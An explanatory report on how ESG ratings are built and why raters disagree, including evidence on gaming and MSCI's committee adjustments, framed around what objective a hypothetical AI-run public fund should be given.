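# ESG Ratings, Greenwashing and the Gaming of Social Metrics: Lessons for an AI-Run Fund's Objective

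## What are ESG ratings, and why would they matter to a fund run by AI?

An ESG rating is a score or grade that a private agency gives a company for its environmental, social and governance record, or for the risks these issues pose to the company. The environmental part covers issues such as carbon emissions and toxic waste. The social part covers how the company treats workers, customers and neighbours, and the governance part covers its board, executive pay, accounting and ethics. The best-known agencies, or raters, are MSCI, Sustainalytics, S&P Global and LSEG (formerly Refinitiv).

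*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) traces ESG ratings to the 1980s, when they served a specialised group of investors that included faith-based organisations. Large financial data firms later bought many of the early raters, and by 2020 more than 3,000 investors, with over $100 trillion between them, had signed a commitment to use ESG information in their decisions.

### From raw data to a letter grade

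MSCI publishes enough of its method for an outsider to follow most of the steps in rating a company. In slides on its latest model, MSCI (2026) illustrated the method with an unnamed US consumer electronics company and made-up values.

MSCI starts with indicators, which are single data points that it converts to scores from 0 to 10. The slides list ten for the issue "privacy and data security", such as the scope of staff training and the frequency of security audits. The company scores 10 on eight of them and 5 on the other two, which cover data protection at its suppliers and its measures against data breaches. Each indicator has a weight of 7.5% or 11.7%, and the weighted average is 9.0. MSCI then subtracts 1.3 points for controversies, which are accidents, lawsuits and other cases in which the company has allegedly done harm. The resulting management score is 7.7.

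Whether 7.7 is good enough depends on how much risk the company runs. A firm that holds personal data on millions of customers needs better safeguards than a gravel pit does. So MSCI also gives each company an exposure score, where 10 means the highest risk, and the electronics company's is 8.5. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024), the version that MSCI retired in March 2026, combines the two numbers like this:

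issue score = 7 − (exposure − management)

An exposure below 2 counts as 2, and the result is limited to between 0 and 10. Here the result is 7 − (8.5 − 7.7) = 6.2, which matches the figure on the newer slides.

MSCI does the same for each environmental and social issue it considers relevant to the industry, which means two to seven issues under the 2024 method. The electronics company also faces issues such as labour standards in its supply chain. It must do worse on some of these, since the slides show 4.5, apparently for the social part as a whole. For governance, each company starts at 10 and loses points for every flaw. Governance makes up at least a third of the total.

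The weighted average of all this is still not the grade. MSCI next compares the company with its industry, by stretching the range between the weakest and strongest peers so that it runs from 0 to 10:

adjusted score = 10 × (company's average − industry minimum) / (industry maximum − industry minimum)

MSCI divides that scale into seven equal bands, one for each letter grade from CCC at the bottom to AAA at the top. The slides don't give the electronics company's grade, so suppose it averages 5.5. In an industry that runs from 2.9 to 8.1, a range that MSCI uses as an example, its adjusted score is 5.0 and its grade is BBB. In an industry that ran from 2.0 to 6.0, the same 5.5 would become 8.75 and earn an AAA. A letter therefore compares a company only with others in its industry, and MSCI says that its assessments "are not absolute". In certain predefined cases, a committee can also change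 the adjusted score before publication.

Much of the data behind ESG ratings comes from the companies themselves. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Process* (2022) lists annual reports, sustainability reports and company websites as sources, along with government data and the news media. MSCI uses only public information, sends no questionnaires, and lets companies check their data for free. Other raters ask companies for data directly. Gaps in the data are common with both approaches. Under MSCI's 2024 method, a company that published no usable injury or fatality rates got a 3 out of 10 for its safety performance, which is below average but well above the lowest possible score.

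### Who pays for the grade and who uses it

Investors pay for ESG ratings. Berg and colleagues contrast this with credit ratings, where the company being rated pays the agency and can shop around for a lenient one. However, MSCI discloses in its small print that some of the companies it rates, or their affiliates, buy research and other products from the MSCI group, so it is not entirely financially independent of them.

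MSCI's *ESG Ratings* page lists pension funds, sovereign wealth funds, endowments and asset managers as users of its ratings. They use the grades to choose shares, monitor risk, report to clients and decide which companies to press for changes. Companies care about the grades because these investors use them. In ERM Sustainability Institute's *Rate the Raters 2025* (2025), a survey of 386 people who work on sustainability in companies, 46% named investor demand as their top reason for dealing with raters. Another 23% named customer demand, up from 7% two years earlier, so the audience for these scores now extends beyond the stock market.

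### Two kinds of materiality

An issue is "material" when it matters enough to count, but people often use the word without saying to whom the issue must matter. Under financial materiality, an issue counts if it affects the company's finances. Under impact materiality, it counts if it is a way the company affects people or the environment.

MSCI (2026) wrote in a May blog post that its ratings have only one purpose, which is to show how well a company can withstand the ESG risks that could hurt its finances. MSCI does not claim to measure a company's effect on the world. Clarity AI, a smaller firm, gives much the same purpose for its own ratings in its *ESG Rating Methodology* (2026).

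A tobacco company shows how far apart the two standards can be. Imagine one with a sound board, clean accounts, safe factories, good treatment of the farmers who supply it and no fresh lawsuits. Its cigarettes cause cancer and heart disease, as cigarettes do. On impact materiality it would be hard to find a worse business. But in the 2024 method tobacco is an industry of its own, so MSCI compares the company only with other tobacco companies. They all sell much the same product, and the harm to smokers, being common to all of them, does little to separate the best from the worst. The company could well reach AAA. (A safeguard exists: if even the best firms in an industry average below 6, MSCI sets the top of the range at 6, and it may then award no AAA there at all.)

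MSCI's model does account for harm to outsiders, which critics sometimes overlook. MSCI picks the issues for each industry by the size of the industry's externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and are not reflected in its price. Coal mining is scored on safety because coal miners die at work. MSCI then applies a financial test when weighting the issues, giving more weight to those likely to affect companies sooner. A large harm with a regulation pending therefore counts for more than an equally large harm that regulators may not address for five years or more.

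MSCI filters controversies similarly. A controversy need not affect a company's rating if MSCI judges that it poses no material risk to the company, and MSCI (2025) planned to reduce the impact of concluded cases in its 2026 model. This is sensible for an investor, since a settled lawsuit no longer threatens earnings, but it doesn't help the people who were hurt.

There is nothing dishonest about rating risk to the company, just as a fire insurer can assess whether a house will burn without judging who lives in it. The problem arises when someone uses that rating to measure the company's good to society.

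### Proxies and how they fail

A proxy is a number used in place of the thing one cares about, such as injuries per thousand employees as a measure of workplace safety. Gaming means improving a proxy without improving what it measures, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. A company games its injury rate if it moves dangerous jobs to a contractor whose accidents are counted in someone else's statistics.

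A cosmetic change raises a company's score without changing its effect on people and the environment. A worked example in MSCI's 2024 method shows how much one could add. A company with no evidence of ethics oversight lost 1.4 of the 10 points for corporate behaviour, while a company with a board-level committee lost none. Such a committee may do real work, but a company would regain the points even if its committee met twice a year and altered no decision. The gain would be small. With governance at a third of the total and an industry range of 2.9 to 8.1, the committee would raise the final adjusted score by about 0.35, or roughly a quarter of the way from one letter rating to the next.

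Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. For example, Berg and colleagues warn that chief executives whose pay depends on one ESG rating might "hit the target" and "miss the point" by focusing on that rating and neglecting other important issues.

Greenwashing means giving a false or misleading impression of environmental performance. The term is commonly used for social performance too. A fund that advertises itself as free of fossil fuels while holding shares in coal mines is greenwashing.

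### A fund with a social term in its objective

Suppose a country puts a large part of its economy's productive capital into a public fund on behalf of its citizens, and an AI system decides what the fund buys and sells, how it votes at shareholder meetings and whom it puts on boards. No such fund exists at that scale. This report uses the "AI fund" as a thought experiment about what objective to give such a manager.

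Return alone would be an odd answer. The citizens who own the fund also work in its factories and breathe the air around them, and a fund that earned another half a per cent by poisoning a river would have made many of its own owners worse off. The simplest way to write down the wish for something more is

objective = R + wS

where the objective is the quantity that the manager must make as large as possible. R is the financial return, say in per cent a year. S is a social score for the whole portfolio, for example the average rating of its companies on a scale from 0 to 10, weighted by the value of each holding. The weight w is an exchange rate: it fixes how much return the fund will give up for one more point of S.

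An AI manager could score each portfolio by adding its percentage return to w times its ESG score, where w is the weight given to ESG. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with an ESG score of 4, and another returns 5% with a score of 7. At w = 0.5 the totals are 8.0 and 8.5, so the manager picks the second portfolio. At w = 0.2 they are 6.8 and 6.4, so it picks the first. At w = 0 it considers only return, like an ordinary investor.

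Somebody then has to supply S, and an existing ESG rating is the obvious candidate. A maximiser needs a number, and "the good of the citizens" isn't one. MSCI grades more than 17,000 issuers on a single scale and recalculates the underlying scores every week. Because an outside agency would produce the number, the fund would not be grading itself. Creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, but ESG performance depends on values that differ from person to person, and Berg and colleagues describe the rater's interpretation of the term as an important part of what it sells. Buying S from a rater could therefore be politically attractive to a legislature, which could avoid, perhaps too easily, a long argument about what the fund is for.

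The way MSCI builds its grade leads to double counting, even before anyone tries to game it. MSCI designs its ratings to capture risks to a company's finances, and promotes them as helping investors build portfolios with better long-term, risk-adjusted returns. If the fund uses that rating as S, much of wS is a second estimate of R, and the formula still mostly leaves out the citizens' other wishes.

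The other difficulty arises when a fund is large enough to change a whole industry. MSCI reviews each industry's minimum and maximum at least once a year, and sets them partly to keep the grades in an industry from all drifting the same way. If a fund owned every steelmaker and made them all safer, their grades might rise for some months and then lose much of the gain at the next review. Whoever drafts the fund's objective could avoid this by using the averages from before the industry adjustment. That would not fix the double counting, which would call for a rater that gives more weight to impact.

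### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics of ESG tend to conflate the claims that raters disagree, that companies game their scores, and that funds misdescribe themselves. All three may be true, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

Berg and colleagues compared six raters' ESG scores for the same 924 companies and found that the raters disagreed, with an average correlation of 0.54. Such disagreement doesn't prove cheating, because honest raters can measure the same thing differently. For example, one may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.

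To show gaming, a researcher needs a company's score over time and a record of its conduct that is not used to calculate the score, such as emissions measured at its smokestacks. A score that rises while those emissions stay flat suggests gaming. Agreement among raters does not rule out gaming, because one well-written policy can raise a company's score with all of them.

Deciding whether a fund misdescribed itself means comparing what its prospectus told investors with what its managers bought or checked. If a regulator fines a fund for skipping the ESG reviews it advertised, the fine doesn't show whether the scores in those reviews were any good.

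The three claims also imply different repairs for the AI fund. If the only problem is that raters disagree, averaging several of them might give a steadier S. Averaging is a weak defence against gaming, though, when all the raters read the same company reports. And a fund can have an excellent S and still mislead its citizens about what it owns. Auditors would have to deal with that, because no improvement to the formula would fix it.

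## How far do ESG raters disagree, and why?

Researchers still quote the average correlation of 0.54, although it comes from ratings for 2014. It remains a good starting point because Berg and colleagues obtained both the scores from six raters and all 709 underlying indicators, which outsiders rarely see. The raters were MSCI, Sustainalytics, S&P Global, Refinitiv, Moody's ESG (formerly Vigeo-Eiris) and KLD, an early American rater that MSCI bought in 2010.

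The comparison includes KLD because most academic research on ESG had used its data, and it uses 2014 because that year had the largest set of companies covered by all six raters. Every rater's average score is higher for these 924 companies than for its full list, so the sample leans towards better performers. Repeating the analysis with 2017 data and without KLD gave very similar results.

### What a correlation of 0.54 looks like

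To compare the six ratings, the researchers put them on a common scale. The average company scores 0, and one unit is one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The correlation between two raters would be 1 if they gave every company the same score on this scale, and about 0 if their scores were unrelated. Across the fifteen pairs of raters, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG agreeing most.

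A correlation of 0.54 means roughly that two raters comparing two randomly chosen companies will agree on which is better about 68% of the time, if the scores follow a bell curve. They would agree 50% of the time if they both guessed.

The gap can be much wider for a single company. A company that Sustainalytics scores 1.5 units above average is in that rater's top tenth, yet some other raters score such companies below average. In one well-known case, Sustainalytics and MSCI gave Nissan low ratings while Refinitiv and RobecoSAM (now part of S&P Global) considered it a leader among its peers, according to *ESG Rating Divergence* (2025), a review of the research.

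Raters agree most about the environmental part, where the average correlation is 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the social part and 0.30 for governance. The low agreement on governance is a little surprising, because so much information about it, such as who sits on a board, is public. It also matters for any fund that uses MSCI's grades, which give governance a lot of weight.

A correlation compares two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha handles all six at once:

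alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when all the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would if their scores were shuffled among the companies. Berg and colleagues got 0.55 for the six ratings, so the raters disagreed 45% as much as shuffled scores would. By the usual rule of thumb, an alpha above 0.8 is good, and anything below 0.667 is too low for even tentative conclusions about the true value.

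### The comparison with credit ratings

Critics of ESG raters usually compare them with credit rating agencies, whose ratings have a correlation of 0.99 according to Berg and colleagues. Two agencies with that correlation would agree about 95% of the time on which of two randomly chosen companies rates higher.

The 0.99 figure is approximate. Credit ratings are letters, so the researchers had to convert them to whole numbers to calculate a correlation, and their data came from a study published in 1998. Other sources give somewhat lower figures, but the gap between credit and ESG ratings is large whichever source is used. *ESG Rating Divergence* puts the correlation between credit ratings above 0.95. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Peer Groups Matter*, cite a 2018 *Wall Street Journal* article in which the share of variation that two raters had in common was nearly 82% for credit ratings and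 only 13% for ESG ratings. Those shares are squared correlations, so they correspond to correlations of about 0.91 and 0.36.

ESG raters have a harder task than credit rating agencies, so their disagreement doesn't show that they are simply worse at their job. A credit agency predicts default, which either happens or doesn't, and works from accounts that follow standards refined over a century. If the borrowers it rated safest kept defaulting, it would soon learn that its ratings were wrong. Sustainalytics has no comparable way to discover that it has misjudged a company's labour practices. Companies also report on ESG under competing standards, many of them voluntary, and largely decide for themselves what to publish.

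Even when raters agree, they can be wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the big credit rating agencies all gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

### Splitting the disagreement into its sources

Chatterji and colleagues (2016) compared six ESG raters, including KLD and the predecessor of Refinitiv's ratings, and proposed that raters disagree because they choose different things to measure and measure the same things inconsistently. *A Legal Origins Perspective on ESG Ratings Disagreement* reports that substantial disagreement remained after the researchers adjusted for the raters' different definitions of responsibility. But the researchers had only a small part of the underlying indicators, so they couldn't say how much each reason contributed.

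With all 709 indicators, Berg and colleagues could. They worked with three possible sources:

- Scope divergence: one rater counts an attribute, such as lobbying, and another leaves it out.
- Measurement divergence: both raters count the attribute but use different indicators for it.
- Weight divergence: raters give the same attribute different importance in the total.

They first sorted the indicators by subject, creating a category for each attribute that at least two raters measured. This produced 64 categories. "Water" contained eleven indicators, including Refinitiv's "Water Recycling" and MSCI's "Water Stress Mgmt". More than 90 indicators had no match at any other rater and were kept separate. Only ten categories, including energy, product safety, and health and safety, appear in all six ratings. Only three raters looked at taxes.

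Next they averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score. They then used regression to find the weights that best predicted a rater's published rating from its category scores. The estimated weights account for 90% to 99% of the variation in ratings for five raters. For MSCI the figure is 79%, apparently because MSCI uses different weights in different industries. Within a single industry, it is well above 90% for MSCI too.

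Their last step was to break down the gap between each pair of raters. The following example uses an invented company, scored on the common scale, where 0 is average, +2 is excellent and −1 is poor.

| Category | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker safety | +2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Water | −1 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Taxes | +2 | 0.2 | not covered | none |

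Rater A's total is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.1, which would put the company well above average. Rater B's total is 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which is below average and 1.6 points lower than Rater A's.

Worker safety accounts for 1.0 of the gap. Both raters give safety half the weight, but A gave a high score for the company's safety training while B counted injuries, so this part is measurement divergence. Taxes add 0.4, which is scope divergence, because B doesn't consider taxes. The raters agree that the company is poor on water, but B gives water more weight, which adds 0.2 of weight divergence.

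Real raters differ in measurement and weight within the same category. Berg and colleagues therefore estimated one common set of weights for each pair of raters, applied it to both to isolate measurement, and treated whatever remained in the shared categories as weight. They did this for all 924 companies and calculated each source's share from the way it moved with the total gap:

share of a source = covariance of its gap with the total gap / variance of the total gap

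The shares add up to 100%, and a share can be negative if its source tends to offset the others. Averaged over the fifteen pairs, measurement contributed 56%, scope 38% and weight 6%.

The sources of disagreement vary widely between pairs of raters. Scope makes up 81% of the divergence between KLD and MSCI, and measurement only 17%. The two have the same owner and probably use much the same data, so this is roughly what one would expect, which is reassuring about the method. Moody's ESG and Refinitiv are at the other extreme, with measurement making up 79% of their divergence. They seem to have similar ideas of what ESG is but reach different findings about companies. MSCI is the only rater for which scope is the biggest source of disagreement with the others, at 68% on average. Its exposure scores have no equivalent among the other five.

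The 6% share for weight is surprisingly small given how much the raters' priorities differ. For KLD the three most important categories are climate risk management, product safety and executive pay. For Moody's ESG they are diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. These differences probably matter so little partly because a rater that likes a company tends to score it well in many categories, and shifting weight between similar scores hardly changes the total.

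### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues found this tendency and call it the rater effect. Psychologists call it the halo effect. For example, a teacher who thinks a pupil is bright may give that pupil a higher mark for the same essay.

To measure the rater effect, the researchers took the scores in all the categories the raters share and tested what explains the differences between them. The company being rated explains 22% of the variation, and adding each rater's general opinion of each company raises this to 38%. Some of that increase could reflect the company's own strengths and weaknesses, so they ran a second version that also allowed for a company being, say, good on water and bad on safety. In that version, adding the raters' general opinions raised the explained share from 47% to 62%, so the rater effect is about 15% of the variation in category scores. A company's particular strengths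 and weaknesses account for about 25%.

Nobody has established the cause. Berg and colleagues suggest that a rater may assign each analyst to companies instead of topics, so that one person's impression of a company colours all its scores. S&P Global also told them that some raters can't give a good score on a questionnaire item that a company left blank, so a company that skips questions gets low scores across categories, whatever its conduct. Raters could also have a commercial reason to favour some companies, and they use discretion, as MSCI's committee does when it changes a score. It is impossible to tell from the 15% whether any of these factors contributes.

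The rater effect weakens a common defence of composite scores, that errors in dozens of small items will cancel out. Some errors do cancel, since the average correlation between raters is 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, but 0.53 for the environmental score as a whole. But errors in the same direction don't cancel, however many items there are. For S&P Global, a tenth of the categories is enough to explain 75% of the rating.

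### Compared with whom?

Raters also disagree because they compare companies with different peers. Most score a company against others in its industry, but they define industries differently. Refinitiv puts British American Tobacco in food and beverages. MSCI and S&P Global both put it in tobacco, but Kim and colleagues point out that S&P Global's tobacco industry had nine companies in 2014, while MSCI's had 36.

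Two raters could agree on every fact about a company, and on all the weights, and still score it differently because they compare it with different industries. Suppose a hypothetical tobacco company earns 6 out of 10 before any comparison with its peers. If tobacco companies range from 3 to 7, an industry adjustment like MSCI's gives it 7.5. If it is instead grouped with food companies, which range from 4 to 9, the same adjustment gives it 4.0, a difference of 3.5 points.

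Kim and colleagues averaged ratings by industry and found that raters disagreed about whole industries roughly as much as they did about individual companies. If raters only made random errors about individual companies, averaging should have removed most of the disagreement.

To see how much peer groups contribute, they took raw figures that both Refinitiv and S&P Global publish for the same items and simulated how each rater would score them. When both raters started from nearly identical measurements, differences in industries and peers explained about 30% of the simulated divergence between industry scores, almost eight times as much as measurement did. Most of the rest came from differences in how the raters convert raw figures to points. In another simulation, one rater used a company's total emissions and the other used its emissions per unit of revenue. The peer effect was then about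 half as large as the measurement effect.

The 30% is a share of the differences between industry averages in a simulation with two raters, so it measures something different from the 56%, 38% and 6%. In the actual scores of individual companies, disagreement about industries accounts for only 4.68% of the variation, about a fifth as much as disagreement about companies. In environmental scores, it accounts for 10.04%, about half as much as disagreement about companies.

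Peer groups therefore make little difference to an investor who wants the best steelmaker. They matter more when an investor must choose between steelmakers and brewers, and a fund that owned most of an economy would constantly have to make such choices.

### Have the raters converged since 2014?

The most detailed recent figures come from a master's thesis, *ESG Rating Divergence and their Predictive Power for Carbon Emissions* (Onuki and Dovidat, 2025). It compared five raters on 478 non-financial companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large European shares, as of February 2025. It used rank correlations, which compare how raters order the companies and ignore the size of the gaps between scores.

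| | Refinitiv | Bloomberg | S&P Global | MSCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 0.49 | | | |
| S&P Global | 0.60 | 0.40 | | |
| MSCI | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.29 | |
| Sustainalytics | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Sustainalytics now publishes a risk score, where higher is worse, so its correlations with the other raters' scores are negative in the thesis. The table reverses the sign of these correlations so that a positive number always means agreement.

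The ten correlations average 0.30, which means two raters would agree on the better of two random companies about 60% of the time. In 2014 Sustainalytics agreed most with the other five raters, but in the new data it agrees least. Its correlations with Refinitiv and Bloomberg are too small to distinguish from zero. Leaving Sustainalytics out raises the average only to 0.38.

Agreement has probably fallen by less than the difference between 0.54 and 0.30, and perhaps not at all. The thesis covers only Europe and uses Bloomberg in place of KLD and Moody's ESG. Its companies are all large, and correlations tend to be lower among companies that resemble each other. Onuki and Dovidat also couldn't determine the exact year of the MSCI, Sustainalytics and S&P Global scores. A fair test would follow the same raters and companies from 2014 to the present.

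The data do more or less rule out strong convergence. If the raters had been moving together for a decade, an average as low as 0.30 among the largest companies in Europe would be very odd. Kim and colleagues also found that disagreement about industries stayed remarkably stable over their study period, and Chatterji and colleagues had seen no improvement between 2003 and 2006. ICMA's *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (2026), a March report by a trade association for the bond markets, still describes the correlation between providers as typically low.

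### Would more disclosure help?

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found that raters disagree more when companies disclose more, although disclosure might be expected to reduce disagreement by leaving raters less to guess. *A Legal Origins Perspective* reports their finding that the growth in ESG disclosure between 2004 and 2016 led to a wider spread of ratings for the same company. A Santander Asset Management guide for investors cites an estimate that moving a company from the 25th to the 75th percentile of disclosure can increase disagreement about it by 22% to 31%.

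This makes sense because raters without data use a default, such as MSCI's 3 out of 10 for missing injury figures. Defaults may differ between raters, but they leave little room for interpretation. If a company then publishes an injury rate that is high but falling, one rater might reward the improvement while another penalises the level, and two scores that were close end up far apart.

The evidence across countries is more mixed. *A Legal Origins Perspective* examined April 2024 scores for 2,392 companies in 53 countries, from the same five raters as the thesis. It compared civil law countries, which tend to regulate through detailed codes and include most of the EU, with common law countries such as the United States and Britain. The raters' scores correlated more strongly in civil law countries, but the spread of scores for the average company was wider there.

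Those two findings can both be true. Suppose one rater gives three companies 50, 60 and 70, and another gives them 70, 80 and 90. Their scores correlate perfectly but differ by 20 points for every company. More disclosure rules could therefore help raters agree on how companies rank without helping them agree on scores. But civil law and common law countries differ in many other ways, so disclosure rules may not be the cause.

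Kim and colleagues found that raters disagree more about industries when the companies are private or operate in countries where a few owners typically control a firm. Such companies disclose less, and the disagreement probably arises because raters then rely on industry benchmarks, which differ from one rater to the next. This doesn't contradict the work of Christensen and colleagues, who studied disagreement over individual companies, which is more common when raters have plenty of data.

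The type of disclosure probably affects agreement between raters more than the amount. Berg and colleagues recommend that regulators harmonise what companies report, so that all raters start from the same reliable figures. Requiring every company to count injuries the same way might well bring ratings closer together, while longer sustainability reports probably wouldn't.

### Is the disagreement legitimate?

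Raters can answer that they sell different products to different customers and try to measure different things, so their scores can differ without contradicting each other. ICMA similarly attributes the low correlations to different assumptions, objectives and methods.

Some of the disagreement is clearly about what ESG ratings should reward or penalize, which more data wouldn't settle. Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese liquor company, tends to get high ratings from Chinese raters and low ones from MSCI and Bloomberg, which mark it down for selling alcohol. Some Chinese raters also count a company's contribution to rural development, which Western raters generally don't. Berg and colleagues accept that raters may legitimately differ over scope and weight, and say that variety may even be desirable because investors want different things. By their figures, differences in scope and weight account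 for 44% of the divergence.

The 56% of disagreement that comes from measurement is harder to excuse, because the raters have chosen the same subject and still reach different conclusions. Berg and colleagues found disagreement even over plain facts, which different values can't explain. Whether the same person is both chair and chief executive is public information, yet Sustainalytics' and Refinitiv's scores for it have a correlation of only 0.59. For membership of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge that companies sign, the correlation is 0.92, still below 1. On lobbying, the correlation between Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG is negative, so companies that score well with one tend to score badly with the other.

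Three of the five raters in the 2025 data describe their purpose in almost the same way. MSCI measures resilience to ESG risks, Sustainalytics measures how much of a company's economic value is at risk from ESG factors, and Bloomberg measures how well a company manages financially material issues. If different purposes caused most of the disagreement, these three should agree with one another more than raters in general do. Their correlations are 0.06, 0.28 and 0.33, an average of 0.22, compared with 0.30 across all ten pairs. Peer groups may explain part of this, but the result counts against the view that the raters just have different aims.

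Still, the 56% isn't an error rate, because the categories are broad and "measurement" includes many choices that a reasonable person might defend. On water, Sustainalytics looks at how much a company uses for its size, while MSCI looks at how the company manages water stress (shortages). A brewery in a desert could do well on one and badly on the other, and neither rater would be wrong. A 2025 OECD study cited by Onuki and Dovidat found that 72% of the ESG metrics it examined were qualitative, which leaves plenty of room for honest differences in judgement.

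The split also depends on how the researchers define the categories they use to compare raters. Berg and colleagues say that if they had matched only identical indicators, all the divergence would have counted as scope, because no two raters would have had any indicators in common. When they used 26 broader categories from an organisation that sets reporting standards, the measurement share rose from 56% to 60%. Under an alternative statistical method, scope was as important as measurement. The most robust result is that weight was minor under both methods. Nobody knows how much of the 56% would remain if all the raters had to answer the same narrow questions.

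The defence holds for a large part of the divergence, though exactly how large is uncertain. It fails for disagreements about facts, which pose a different problem for the AI fund. A legislature could settle scope and weight by deciding which issues the fund should consider and how much each should count. The fund could then buy the raters' indicators and combine them accordingly, as Berg and colleagues suggest investors do. But a vote can't establish whether a particular mine is safe. Averaging several raters' findings might help, although Berg and colleagues warn that it may not work well, because the rater effect shows that the raters' errors aren't random.

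ESG ratings can diverge without any rated company doing anything to cause it, so divergence alone is not evidence of gaming. Most of the divergence between KLD and MSCI, for example, comes from one owner selling two products with different contents.

Raters have no agreed way to measure ESG performance, which makes gaming harder to detect. If a company's rating rises at S&P Global and falls at MSCI in the same year, the company can advertise the rise and ignore the fall. An outsider who has only the two ratings can't tell whether the company treats its workers any better than before.

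## Do the raters' own interests affect the scores?

A fund that can hold only highly rated companies has to trade when a grade changes, and trading costs money. A rater that sells to such funds therefore has a reason to keep grades the same even when its data change. *The Traffic Light Effect in ESG Ratings* (2026), a working paper by Florian Berg, Jess Cornaggia, Cristian Foroni and Francesco Tripoli, argues that MSCI did this for years. MSCI rejects the paper's claims. Berg also led the comparison of six raters in *Aggregate Confusion*.

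### Scores that stop just short of the line

On MSCI's scale from 0 to 10, the line between AA and AAA is at about 8.57. Normally MSCI's model decides on which side of a line a company falls. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026), a July press release from Berg's university, lists four situations that could send a case to a committee:

- The model proposes an upgrade to AAA or a downgrade to CCC.
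- The model proposes a change of two or more grades.
- The analyst thinks the model's grade doesn't fit the company's actual situation.
- The quality or coverage of the data is in doubt.

To find out what the committees did, the researchers took MSCI's monthly ratings for 2014 to 2022, which cover around 16,000 companies a year. They worked backwards from the published ratings to the score each company would have had if MSCI had followed its documented rules, then compared the two.

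The published scores clustered just below the threshold for an upgrade and just above the threshold for a downgrade. The rebuilt scores did not. For example, a hypothetical company with a rebuilt score of 8.7 might appear in MSCI's data with 8.5 and stay at AA. The researchers conclude that committees, not the formula, kept companies from crossing the thresholds.

The adjustments were also larger when the model's grade differed from a competitor's, and smaller when the raters already disagreed with each other. This may be due to copying, but the raters may also have been responding independently to the same events. If a dam bursts at a mine, every rater will probably mark the owner down without looking at the others' ratings.

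To separate the two explanations, the researchers used both the original and rewritten scores of a competitor that overhauled its method in 2020 and rewrote its whole history of scores. MSCI's adjustments followed the scores that existed when its committees met, not the later versions. According to MIT Sloan, this rules out the more ordinary explanation. That seems a bit strong, because the competitor's original scores came from the same years as MSCI's decisions, so both raters were working from the same news and company reports. Their scores could easily agree with each other more than either set agrees with scores from a 2020 method.

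The study found that 24.3% of 129,702 reassessed firm-years (one company in one year) ended with a new letter grade, but this share is hard to interpret. The press release describes them all as committee reassessments and presents the low share as a sign that MSCI rarely lets ratings change. The total more likely counts ordinary yearly reviews, because nine years of ratings for 16,000 companies make about 144,000 firm-years, and the committees would have had to review nine-tenths of them. In its defence, MSCI points out that at least 25% of its ratings change every year. The two sides draw opposite conclusions from roughly the same number, which can't support either until somebody works out how many grades should have changed.

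Upgrades outnumbered downgrades by 20,588 to 10,944, which could mean that MSCI responded more readily to good news than to bad. It could also mean that companies got better at what MSCI measures.

The researchers also found a cost to investors. After MSCI published a downgrade, the company's shares fell by an average of 2.8% over the next year. When a committee had apparently stopped a downgrade, the shares didn't fall. The researchers think this is because the market never received the warning. However, the shares would also have held steady if the committee had been right and the company was in better shape than the model's score implied.

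### What MSCI answered

MSCI published its reply on 19 May 2026. Its first objection is that the researchers couldn't accurately rebuild its scores, because some parameters change during the year and the researchers ignored a 2020 method update. Errors in the rebuilt scores wouldn't affect the piles in the published scores, but they could blur a pile that existed before any committee met, which would undermine the claim that committees created the piles. MSCI says that it discloses committee adjustments and gives clients the scores from before the adjustment. If those records go back to 2014, comparing them with the rebuilt scores would show whether the reconstruction hid any earlier piles.

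MSCI also published a chart of its April 2026 scores for 9,052 companies and other issuers. The distribution is fairly smooth apart from spikes at 0 and 10, which come from cutting off the scale at both ends. But the study ends in 2022, so the chart doesn't contradict it. The same chart for 2018 would be a much better answer. MSCI adds that where "historical patterns occurred" it found them and fixed them by updating its method, which reads more like a partial admission than a denial.

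On copying, MSCI says that its analysts have no access to competitors' ESG scores. Outsiders can't check this with rating data. MSCI also points out that *Aggregate Confusion* found its ratings to have some of the lowest correlations with those of other raters. That's a weak argument, because a committee could move some borderline companies' ratings closer to competitors' ratings while the overall correlations stayed low.

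MSCI had already made stability an explicit part of its method by the time it replied. It told clients in February that its 2026 model has a buffer of 0.1 points on each side of every line between grades. A AAA company that slips just below 8.57 now keeps its AAA until it falls below 8.471. In simulations, this reduced rating changes among borderline companies by about 5%. The rule is an improvement on a committee's discretion because it is public and works the same way for upgrades and downgrades. But it affects only the grades, so it doesn't make the underlying scores cluster. The smooth chart of scores from April 2026, a month after the new model's planned launch, is therefore weak evidence of whether grades are sticky today.

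The bunching in the older scores is probably real, and the committees are its most likely cause. The evidence that they were watching competitors is weaker.

Stability isn't necessarily a fault. Berg said that if investors want it "they should be able to buy it", though he doubts that every investor does. It would be a poor purchase for the AI fund, because trading costs already reduce R in its objective. If the rater also smooths S to save its clients from trading, the fund allows for those costs twice and learns late that a company has got worse.

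### Refinitiv's changing past

Refinitiv often changed its ESG scores for past years, and often did so without announcing it. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, examined these changes. Liang (2021), commenting on an earlier version of their paper in *Discussion of "Rewriting History II"*, reports that they compared data downloaded in September 2018 and September 2020. The later score was lower for 87% of the observations.

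The two versions of the data gave different results when used to sort companies into better and worse groups. They also gave different results on whether companies with high scores have better-performing shares, which many investors care about. *Is History Repeating Itself?* found a positive link in the rewritten data and none in the original data. It also found that the rewriting was still going on.

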